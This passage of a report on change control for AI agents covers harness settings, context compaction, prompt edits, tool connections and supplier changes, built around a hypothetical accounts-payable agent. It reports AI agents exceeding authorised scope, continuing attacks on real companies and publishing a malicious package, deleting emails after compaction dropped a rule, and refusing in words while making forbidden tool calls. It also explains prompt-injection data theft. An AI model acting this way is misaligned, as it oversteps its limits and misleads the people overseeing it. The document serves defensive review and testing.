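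Two tests comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra had opposite results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new evaluation of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible, based on an earlier incident in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, exceeded its authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. The British government's AI Security Institute also tested both models, in simulated cybersecurity work. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed unsanctioned attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which had a smaller set of tests. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra continued after being told explicitly that anything not listed was out of scope.

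Both results may be correct. The institute ran its tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and it cautions that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. OpenAI based its evaluation on one known incident, and a model can improve on the kind of failure its developer has studied without improving on others. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. A buyer who had read only one of the results would have been confident about whether the change was an improvement, and the other result would have contradicted that conclusion. Neither test involved an invoice, so the finance department would still have to run its own test.

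## Changing prompts, defaults and context handling

An operator can change an agent's behaviour a great deal without replacing its model, because the agent's answers also depend on what the harness gives the model and how much work it lets the model do. Teams usually edit these settings for good reasons, such as speed, lower cost or tidier answers.

### What each control does

A system prompt is one of several influences on what a model writes next, and the model does not execute it like code. A sentence in the prompt can therefore affect behaviour that its author was not thinking about. An instruction to keep notes short, for example, could lead the accounts-payable agent to leave out the remark about a changed account number. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, says in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*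 (2025) that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts".

The reasoning effort setting controls how much intermediate reasoning the model writes. More reasoning usually gives better results, but it takes longer and costs more. At low effort, the agent might match an invoice to a supplier by name without comparing the account numbers.

The context is everything the model receives at one step. It has a maximum size, so on a long run the harness must leave something out. Rolling truncation deletes the oldest messages. Compaction replaces older history with a summary, which a language model usually writes. The harness can also keep or delete the model's earlier reasoning. In each case the model works from whatever remains, and no error message appears.

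Run limits cap the steps, time, tokens or money an agent can use. A low cap may stop the agent after it has created a supplier record but before it has drafted the payment, leaving the clerk with half-finished work. A high cap gives a persistent model more attempts to get around an obstacle. Someone who raises the cap from 20 steps to 60 because runs on long invoices are being cut off may therefore also weaken a safeguard.

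### Three changes to Claude Code

In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code complained for weeks that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, points out that all three were in the harness, not the models.

| Change | In force | Purpose | Effect |
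|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Avoid waits so long that the interface seemed frozen | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Deletion of older reasoning after an hour's idleness | 26 March to 10 April | Make it faster and cheaper to resume a session | A bug repeated the deletion on every turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive |
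| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Make Opus 4.7 less wordy | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

Anthropic tested medium effort before making it the default and found slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. It explained the change to users in the product, but misjudged whether they cared more about intelligence or speed. It then added notices and a selector so that people could switch back, but most stayed on medium. Because most users keep the default, changing it changes the product for them even if they can switch back.

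The second change concerned a cache, which stores recently processed text so that the next request costs less. After a session has been idle for an hour, the cached text is gone and the harness must send the history again at full cost. Anthropic planned to delete the old reasoning once at that point and then go back to keeping all of it. The aim was to reduce costs (InfoQ, 2026). Because of a bug, the code went on deleting reasoning for the rest of the session, so each request kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn was lost. The agent had less and less record of why it was doing what it did. The deletions also made later requests miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

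This fault got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and the company's own staff, who use the product daily. Anthropic gives several reasons:

- The bug appeared only in sessions that someone had left idle for more than an hour.
- It arose where Claude Code's context management, the programming interface and the model's reasoning feature met. When Anthropic later gave its review tool the faulty change together with all the relevant code repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.
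- An unrelated internal experiment with message queues made the fault harder to reproduce.
- A separate change to the way the product displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The design was acceptable but the installed system did not match it, which is the kind of fault the chemical rule's pre-startup review should discover. But the check has to reproduce the condition the change affects. Here that would have meant leaving a session idle for an hour, resuming it, and counting the reasoning blocks in the next few requests. That count would have exposed the fault sooner than any judgement about the quality of the agent's code.

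The length limits allowed at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more. Anthropic found no regression in several weeks of internal tests. During the later investigation, it used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, a method called ablation. One evaluation showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.7, the model the limits were written for, and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic doesn't report how much the results varied between repeated runs, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, though a similar drop on two models is less likely to be chance than a drop on one.

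The complaints did not make these changes apparent. The lower effort affected people who kept the default, while the caching fault affected people who returned to an idle session. Both were in force from 26 March to 7 April, when Anthropic restored the old default. The forgetfulness continued until 10 April, and the length limits arrived on 16 April. Across all users, the result was a long, uneven decline with no obvious beginning. Anthropic started looking into reports in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the normal variation in feedback. A dated log of changes that records which users each one affected would help an investigator separate such effects.

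Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continues to test the effect of removing individual lines. It has built tools that make prompt edits easier to review and audit, and it limits instructions meant for one model to that model. More of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code, and it will give its code-review tool more of the surrounding code. It will also put changes that might reduce intelligence through a broader set of tests, a waiting period and a gradual release.

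These measures suit the prompt change better than the caching change. Deleting old reasoning was supposed to save resources with no downside, so a team that screens changes by their purpose might not have flagged it as one that could reduce intelligence. The measures also don't guarantee that pre-release testing will include a session left idle for an hour.

### When the missing context is a rule

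Anthropic's report describes quality failures and mentions no safety incident. The bug deleted the agent's reasoning but not users' messages, so the agent would still have seen a rule that a user had typed but not a conclusion it had drawn itself. Suppose the accounts-payable agent notices that an invoice's letterhead looks altered and decides to leave the invoice for the clerk. Once the harness has deleted that reasoning, the agent sees a legible invoice, a matching supplier and no draft, and the natural next step is to write the draft.

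That example is conjecture, but *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar failure, in which compaction removes the rule itself. The researchers gave an agent an inbox and asked it to suggest deletions, but not to act until told. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness replaced it with a summary. The agent then received a scripted message, such as "continue", that gave no permission to delete anything. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

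The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Two of those 25 sessions (8%) ended in deletions, compared with 28 of the other 75 (37%). Repeating the instruction straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have occurred because a summary can also change the description of the task. In one session that the researchers reproduce, the summary had turned the request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional email and spam.

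In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) ran seven models through nine tasks. Each task gave the agent a rule, then a stretch of ordinary work, then a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule with the full history in context. After compaction, the models broke it in 30% of episodes, with rates for individual models ranging from 0% to 59%. Violations rose by 6 percentage points for rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, and by 50 points for a company's own rules, such as a spending limit. An accounts-payable agent depends mostly on company rules, because no model learns in training that this particular company phones suppliers about new bank details.

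The effect of compaction depended heavily on where the operator put the rule. In a smaller test with three models and only company rules, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was a standing instruction from the user, 45 when it was an entry in memory, and 33 when it was in text that a tool had returned. Reinserting the rule after every compaction brought violations back to zero and used about 47 tokens.

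Chen also varied which model wrote the summary. With GLM-5.1 as the agent, violations were 7% when GLM-5.1 wrote the summary and 53% when DeepSeek did. Cutting the summary's length limit from 300 words to 15 raised violations from 7% to 28%. These results suggest that tightening the length limit can disable a safeguard, and so can switching to a cheaper summarising model, which many teams would regard as a minor change. Chen deliberately chose tight summaries and always followed them with a forbidden request, so the rates don't predict how often violations would occur in everyday use.

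Ordinary performance tests are unlikely to reveal that compaction has dropped rules. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that forcing models with very large contexts to compact early barely changed their task scores. Yet on average about one rule in three was missing after the first compaction and two in three after the tenth. In real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

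Summaries tend to omit instructions such as a clerk's "hold everything from this supplier until I have phoned them". Wang and colleagues tested a program that extracts such constraints and stores them outside the summary. It kept more than 90% of them, while ordinary compaction methods kept 17% on average. For a hold on payments, it would be safer still to set a flag on the supplier's record and have the payment tool check it, so that the hold doesn't depend on the model's context.

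### Higher scores from the same model

The context settings that put rules at risk can also make an agent far more capable. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move and used rolling truncation. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction, the same model scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI benefits from high scores for its models, and it reports only the combined effect of the two settings. Still, the caching bug in Claude Code did something close to discarding reasoning on every turn, and this result suggests that doing so can greatly reduce an agent's performance on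 long tasks.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, found an even larger gap. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives ARC Prize's scores for the model on two harnesses, published on the same day. The Standard harness is the same for every supplier's model and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long histories. Astra's best scores were 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter.

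| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effect of reasoning effort depended almost entirely on the context handling. Going from high to medium effort lowered the score by 16 points on the Standard harness and by 1.5 on the Provider Adapter. An operator whose tests showed that medium effort was harmless on an agent with good context handling could not rely on that result after changing the context handling. Some Claude Code sessions in late March and early April had both reduced effort and missing reasoning. The combination may have done more damage than either alone, though Anthropic does not report on this.

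The two scores also show how easily people credit a model with results that depend on its harness. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7%. A finance department that upgrades its model and its context handling in the same week will have similar difficulty telling which change caused its results.

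A change that makes an agent cheaper and better would probably pass most reviews quickly. Astra's best run on the Provider Adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for its best on the Standard harness. Anthropic's new waiting periods are for changes that might reduce intelligence, so they would not necessarily apply. But the old hazard analysis may have relied on the agent's failures. An accounts-payable agent that used to lose track of long email threads left the difficult suppliers to the clerk. With its reasoning intact, it might follow the whole thread, conclude that the new bank details are genuine and draft the payment. Runs with the Provider Adapter were also about 3.7 times as fast on the games that both harnesses solved, and a similar speedup in the finance department would fill the clerk's queue faster than one person can read it.

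### Two incidents with Grok

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers people who mention it on the social network X. Early on 14 May 2025, it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that, according to xAI, someone had circumvented the company's review process and edited the bot's prompt so that it gave a specific response on a political topic. xAI said it would publish its system prompts, add checks to stop employees from editing them without review, and have a team watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed. The company had also blamed an unapproved prompt edit for an incident in February.

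In July, Grok produced a stream of extremist posts and called itself "MechaHitler". A statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* attributed this to a 7 July update to code that ran before the bot received a post. The update, which was live for 16 hours, unexpectedly added a set of deprecated instructions to the model's input. xAI said the underlying language model had played no part.

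xAI then ran ablations to find out which instructions mattered. The passage that Willison (2025) reproduces names three. One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct, another asked it to reflect the tone and context of the post, and the third asked it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values and to match earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech.

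Almost any reviewer who read the May edit would have rejected it, but one person could change the live prompt without anyone else reading it. A more thorough review would not have helped, because the person who made the edit avoided review altogether. A technical lock would have helped, by letting the live system load a prompt only after someone other than its author had approved it.

A careful reader of the prompt could have missed the July fault. Code added the text later, so the prompt file may have looked normal, and publishing that file, as xAI had promised in May, offered little protection. A code reviewer might have seen only a routine update. Comparing the complete text that reached the model before and after the update would have revealed the extra lines, but the reviewer might not have objected to them. Chatbot prompts often include an instruction to match the tone of a conversation,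 which looks dangerous only to someone who thinks of a thread full of abuse. The update therefore also needed a test on hostile threads. Both explanations come from xAI alone, and outsiders cannot verify either.

Errors can enter the accounts-payable agent's system prompt in two ways. An employee can edit the prompt directly, or a developer can change the program that assembles it from templates, supplier notes and old settings. Change control that covers only the prompt file misses changes to that program.

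### Safety under different harnesses

Several research groups in 2026 held the model fixed and measured its safety under different harnesses. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to GPT models with no harness and inside five harnesses for scientific work. They tried each request three times and counted it as a failure if any answer was harmful. Without a harness, GPT-5.2 failed on 2% of the plainly worded requests. Its failure rate rose to 20% inside ChemToolAgent, 24% inside Biomni and 72% inside DrugAgent, but barely changed inside the other two.

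Newer models did better with plain requests, and GPT-6-Luna got no worse in any of the five harnesses. But when an attack rewrote each request based on the model's previous answers, GPT-5.5's rate of harmful answers rose from 2% without a harness to between 38% and 60% with one. A language model judged which answers were harmful, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain. The harnesses differ in prompts, repeated model calls and tools, and the researchers do not know which of these caused the change. They recommend retesting safety whenever the model, instructions, tools or control logic change.

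Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, studied prompt injection, which is closer to the dangers that the accounts-payable agent faces. They ran 128 cases three times on each combination of model and harness. These are the shares of runs in which the attack succeeded, for the four models that they tried on all three harnesses:

| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
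| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |

GLM-5.2 completed the user's task in at least 92.9% of runs on every harness, but attacks succeeded one time in eight in one configuration and more than half the time in another. A test of usefulness would have shown little difference between the two. Moving from OpenClaw to Hermes cut the attack success rate by more than half for GLM-5.2 but raised it by 11 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A company therefore cannot assume that a harness with a good record on one model will be as safe with the company's own model.

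The harness also affects how often agents damage their own correct work, and the effect varies by model. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), users falsely accused coding agents of mistakes. Grok-4.5 then damaged correct work 27.3% of the time on the Claude Code harness and 43.1% of the time on OpenCode. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed between 47.9% and 49.9% on every harness, and MiniMax-M3 did less damage on the other harnesses than on Claude Code. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models on up to five coding harnesses and found that the choice of harness affected safety more for stronger models, while weaker models remained vulnerable on all of them.

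Changing the model still has a larger effect than changing the harness, although a harness change can turn an acceptable configuration into an unacceptable one. In *ActBench* (2026), six harnesses running DeepSeek-V4-Pro all failed on at least 73.7% of malicious runs, so they differed by at most 26.3 points, and changing the model made a much larger difference. Bai and colleagues found the same pattern. Among the four models in the table, the gap between the best and the worst on a single harness is 43 to 51 points, while the gap between harnesses for a single model is 16 to 42.

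All these experiments compare whole harnesses, which differ in far more ways than a prompt does before and after an edit, so the results cannot be used to predict what one new sentence will do. The length of an edit is no guide either, since a few ordinary lines caused problems in Claude Code and Grok. Anthropic and xAI both identified the responsible lines by ablation, but only after users had been affected. The finance department could use the same method before a release by running last month's invoices with and without each new line, including some invoices with altered bank details.

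## Adding tools, data sources and access

A new tool gives an agent abilities that a new prompt can't. How much danger the tool adds depends on what the agent can already access. Suppose a company connects the same web search tool to two agents. One summarises public news and holds nothing confidential, so its searches can reveal little. The other handles accounts payable and can read suppliers' bank details. A hidden instruction in an invoice could lead it to include those details in a search, which would send them outside the company. A reviewer who examined only the search tool would miss this difference in risk.

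### Four effects of a connection

A new connection can let an agent take new actions, read untrusted text, access sensitive data, or send data outside the company. Untrusted text is any text that someone outside the company can write or alter.

| Effect | Example in the accounts-payable agent | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| New action | Permission to edit supplier records | The agent overwrites a correct account number |
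| New source of untrusted text | Access to a portal where suppliers post messages | The model obeys an instruction in a stranger's message |
| New sensitive data | Read access to the payroll file | Salaries appear in a note on a draft payment |
| New way for data to leave | A tool for writing to suppliers | One supplier receives another's bank details |

Many tools have more than one of these effects, and a tool's name can be misleading. A web search tool, for example, brings in information but also sends data out in its search terms. In September 2025 Notion, which makes workplace software, released agents that could search the web. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a researcher's test, published the next day, in which hidden text in a PDF caused the agent to leak confidential client data through its search tool. A reviewer who had classed the tool as read-only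 would have missed this danger.

### Three dangerous ingredients

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) argues that an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send data out. The attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads. This technique, called prompt injection, works because the model receives that content and its operator's instructions as one sequence of text. If the agent can also read private data and send messages, the hidden instructions can tell it to send that data to the attacker. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents this kind of theft.

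Tools that each come from a reputable maker and pass their own security review can still be dangerous in combination. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents, encourages people to combine tools from different makers. Willison observes that companies usually fix such flaws in their own products by removing the route for sending data out, but they cannot do this for combinations that customers assemble. A single connection can also supply all three ingredients. GitHub's MCP server, for example, could read public reports that anyone can file, open private code, and publish proposed changes.

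Willison argues against relying on better models and filters to stop the hidden instructions. He says a filter that catches 95% of attacks fails by the standards of software security, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

The best evidence for the objection came in August 2026, when Anthropic published an evaluation it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs. All 720 attack attempts, based on 72 scenarios, failed against three recent Claude models running in Claude Code's auto mode, which blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. Willison would like to believe the problem is solved but wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any such mode could detect a malicious software package that looks like an ordinary part of the job. The evaluation also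 covered only those 72 scenarios and only Claude Code's own harness, so closing a channel in code is still the safer choice.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT limits the outgoing requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI says hidden instructions can still reach the model and affect its answers.

### Counting the routes

Willison's test gives a yes or a no. A reviewer also needs to know where to look, and can find out by listing the agent's untrusted sources, sensitive stores and outward channels. Every combination of one from each list is a route to examine:

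routes = untrusted sources × sensitive stores × outward channels

The accounts-payable agent starts with two untrusted sources, the invoices and their accompanying emails. It has three sensitive stores: the supplier records, the queue of draft payments and its own memory. It has no outward channel, because its drafts go only to the clerk. The finance department then adds a tool for writing to suppliers and, later, a web lookup for checking company details. The lookup reads pages that strangers have written and sends requests to their sites, so it adds both an untrusted source and an outward channel.

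| Configuration | Sources | Stores | Channels | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| With the tool for writing to suppliers | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| With that tool and the web lookup | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |

The lookup adds 12 routes here, but it would have added 9 if the department had installed it first. Order matters even more for the payroll file, which adds six routes when connected to the final version of the agent and none when connected to the original. A reviewer could reasonably approve the connection to the original agent because no data can leave. That approval is sound only while the agent has no outward channel, so somebody has to reopen it when the department adds the tool for writing to suppliers.

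A count of zero is reliable only if the search for channels was thorough and included those that seem internal. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let an agent email its own user without approval. When the user opened these messages, they could load images from outside sites, and the image requests could carry data away. If the clerk's screen loads outside images in the agent's notes, the accounts-payable agent had one channel and six routes from the start. A list of permitted sites can also leave a channel open. Salesforce's AgentForce still permitted a web domain that had expired, and security researchers registered it and received customer data in a demonstration.

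The formula counts routes but doesn't measure how likely each one is to be used. Having eighteen routes instead of six does not make a theft three times as likely, and one unrestricted route can matter more than all the others. The tool for writing to suppliers counts as a channel even if it can only fill in an invoice number on a fixed template and so can carry very little information. The total also depends on how finely the reviewer divides things up, so comparisons before and after a change need to use the same divisions.

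The count also leaves out harmful actions inside the system. The original agent scores zero, yet a hidden instruction in an invoice could still lead it to draft a payment to a fraudster or create a false supplier record, neither of which sends data out. Finding these hazards requires a second list that pairs each source of untrusted text with each action the agent can take. The original agent has two sources and two such actions, which makes four pairs to examine. Mistakes need a separate check, because an agent can overwrite the wrong record without any attacker.

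Operators often add an approval step to control a new action. Anthropic measured how well this works with 1,053 paid testers of Claude Code. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. Anthropic calculated that auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands. Anthropic was arguing for auto mode, and approving payments differs from approving code. Still, a department that relies on its clerk to approve payments should plant a few false invoices in the queue and count how many the clerk catches.

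### Refusing in words and acting anyway

The number of routes does not show how readily a model will misuse a tool. A developer's published refusal rates may not measure this either, because most safety tests score what a model writes rather than what it does. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested whether models that refuse in words also refrain from acting.

The researchers gave six models simulated tools in six fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. The tools returned invented data with personal details planted in it, and a program checked each call against rules on what was forbidden. Each field had nine requests. Two were legitimate and seven sought forbidden data, five of them using a known jailbreak technique. They also tested three system prompts. The neutral one told the model to use its tools to help the user, the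 safety one added an instruction to check authorisation before each call, and the encouraging one told the model to call tools first and to use all of them. With two wordings of each request, three levels of enforcement and three repeats, the researchers collected 17,420 usable results.

These are the shares of runs with harmful requests in which the model attempted no forbidden call:

| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety prompt | Encouraging prompt |
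|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

A written refusal did not reliably mean that the model had avoided forbidden calls. Under the safety prompt, 219 of about 4,500 runs ended in a written refusal even though the model had attempted a forbidden call. Under the encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in writing in 266 runs and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79%, compared with 7% for Claude.

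Some of these contradictions are less serious than they sound. The researchers scored the final answer, which comes after the tool calls, so a model may have fetched the data, seen that it was sensitive and declined to pass it on. Even in those cases, the query had gone through. In four of the six fields, any call to a tool that held sensitive data counted as forbidden, even if the request was narrow.

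Claude's lead also came mostly from using tools less. It made no calls in 74% of the neutral runs. In runs with at least one call, each model avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. DeepSeek oddly improved under the encouraging prompt, again because it called fewer tools, for unknown reasons. If a model looks safe because it seldom calls tools, that is little reassurance to a company that needs its agent to call them.

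A new tool often comes with a prompt edit. If the agent ignores its new web lookup, for example, somebody will probably add a line telling it to use its tools more. In the study, such a line raised the rate of forbidden calls even on innocent requests, from 1.8% to 7.7%. DeepSeek, asked to check a single logging setting, found it and then requested the whole configuration. A lookup tool that returns only one record at a time would limit the damage from such extra requests.

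Blocking forbidden calls in code reduced the harm, but the models tried them about as often as they did without blocking. The study was too small to detect a change of less than about 10 points in that rate. Leaks of personal data into the answers fell by 6 to 31 points under the neutral prompt. In one run, Claude recognised an attempt to manipulate it and still requested four live credentials, reasoning that the access controls would block the requests if necessary. The controls did block them, but the runs without enforcement had no such controls.

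The rates were measured with simulated tools, mostly hostile requests, and models that now have newer versions, so they can't be used to predict what an invoice agent would do today. They are still a reason for the finance department to score the tool calls in its own trials as well as the notes.

### Asana's new integration

A connection can expose data even if the agent behaves well. Asana, which makes project management software, launched an optional MCP server in early May 2025, according to SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025). On 4 June the company found a bug that could have let users of the server see other organisations' data. UpGuard (2025) notes that no outside attack caused the incident. Asana estimated that about 1,000 customers were affected, and the data at risk included task details, comments and uploaded files, according to Security Boulevard's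 *SaaS Security Alert* (2025). The exposure was limited to each user's access scope but lasted about a month, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*.

Customers could not have foreseen this bug by counting routes. It needed no hidden instruction or outgoing message, because the server itself failed to keep organisations apart. The formula is reliable only if each tool works as its maker intended, which a customer usually cannot check. But a customer can choose how much to connect. One that had tried the server on a single unimportant project for the first month would probably have exposed little important data.

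Asana kept the server offline from 5 to 17 June and reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect by hand. That would have been a good time for a company without a list of its connections to make one.

### An internet connection nobody had recorded

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes internet access that the people in charge did not know about. Anthropic was testing how well its models could break into computer systems, using exercises built by another firm, Irregular. Each exercise had a fictional target and a hidden piece of information to find. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet connection, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left one open.

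In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model might have got online. It found six in which a model had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time it published had not noticed the break-ins. A random check of 1,000 transcripts would have had roughly a 4% chance of including any of the six. Security researcher Charlie Eriksen was concerned that the tests seemed to lack real-time monitoring (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*).

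The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

| Model | What it concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The target was a real company | Continued the attack in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | The internet might be real, but was probably a simulation | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed |
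| Internal research model (one run) | The internet was a simulation, then later that the target was a real company | Stopped, after it had already broken in |

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, and noted that the newest model had stopped by itself. It revised this account in September, after finding a batch of transcripts that its first search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, which brought the total to seven runs. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. The company now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and were reckless in pursuing the task.

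Mythos 5 showed the clearest sign of biased interpretation. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the results of its tool calls one at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1% of its actions. In replays, stronger hints that the internet was real made the model mention the possibility more often but hardly changed what it did. An unambiguous statement that the internet was real stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

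Opus 4.7 identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched the fictional target. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to proceed. An accounts-payable agent could similarly assume that a payroll file is part of its task because its login opens the file. Stating what is in scope helps, but the effect may fade quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the permitted targets was the most recent item in its context, but in only 40% when the reminder was three turns old.

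The research model's decision to stop may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. But in another test, the instructions offered a penalty-free command for ending the task if the environment had failed, and the model always used it within four turns of discovering that its original target was gone. Some additions therefore make an agent safer. The accounts-payable agent, for example, could have a tool that returns an invoice to the clerk with a reason.

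An accurate description of the connection would not have been enough by itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions a separate test in which the AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions online. These were tests of hacking without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Its conclusions about its own models await an outside check. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, is investigating the incidents, and the report on Anthropic that it published in November covers a different subject, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

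### What the record of connections must hold

An operator needs an entry for every tool, data source and network path, with enough detail for a reviewer to work out the four effects and count the routes. For the tool that writes to suppliers, an entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool | Name, maker, version and the description that the model reads |
| Owner | Head of accounts payable |
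| Actions | Sends email, which nobody can recall |
| Untrusted text it brings in | None directly; replies arrive through the mailbox |
| Sensitive data it can read | Suppliers' names and email addresses |
| Where it can send data | Addresses in the supplier records |
| Account and permissions | Its own account, which can send mail but not read it |
| Limits enforced in code | Permitted addresses; 20 messages a day |
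| Limits stated only in the prompt | No bank details in messages |
| Last test | 3 March: a message to an unlisted address failed |

Cartagena and Teixeira propose that tool definitions should state how much personal data a tool exposes, whether its actions are reversible and what authorisation it needs. They leave open whether models would behave better with this information, but human reviewers could use it straight away. A tool's version and description matter because its maker can change the tool later. Separating limits enforced in code from limits written in the prompt lets the reviewer see which ones depend on the model following instructions.

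The account field matters because a connection carries the permissions of whoever made it. In April 2026 the web-hosting company Vercel disclosed that an intruder had reached some of its internal systems. SecurityBrief UK's *Vercel breach linked to compromised Context.ai integration* (2026) reports that an employee had linked an outside AI tool to a company Google account. The attacker compromised the tool's maker and used the link to take over the employee's account. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026) quotes Vercel's warning that the same compromise may have affected hundreds of the tool's users at many organisations. A record that lists only what the IT department installed will omit links that employees make themselves, so the operator should regularly compare it with the permissions employees have granted.

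Entries recording that an agent lacks some kind of access need testing too. In Anthropic's exercises, "no internet connection" was an untested statement, and the company says checking every path beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The check has to cover the other machines the agent can reach, because the internal research model got online through its targets. Testing only from the model's own machine might not have revealed that route.

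Reviewers also have to read the entries together. The tool that emails suppliers can send only to addresses in the supplier records, but the agent can also create those records. A hidden instruction could make the agent add a false supplier and then email the address it has just stored. The limit works only if a clerk confirms each new record before the email tool can use it.

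## Changes made by suppliers

A record of an agent's connections can become wrong within a week even if nobody in the company changes anything. Other firms run much of the accounts-payable agent. One hosts the model, and another may maintain the tool that writes to the company's suppliers. Either firm can change its part while the name in the configuration stays the same, so the finance department may not know there is a change to review. The model's host can update the model, send some requests to a different one, or retire a version on a fixed date. The firm that maintains the tool can change its code or the description that the model reads.

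### An update under the same name

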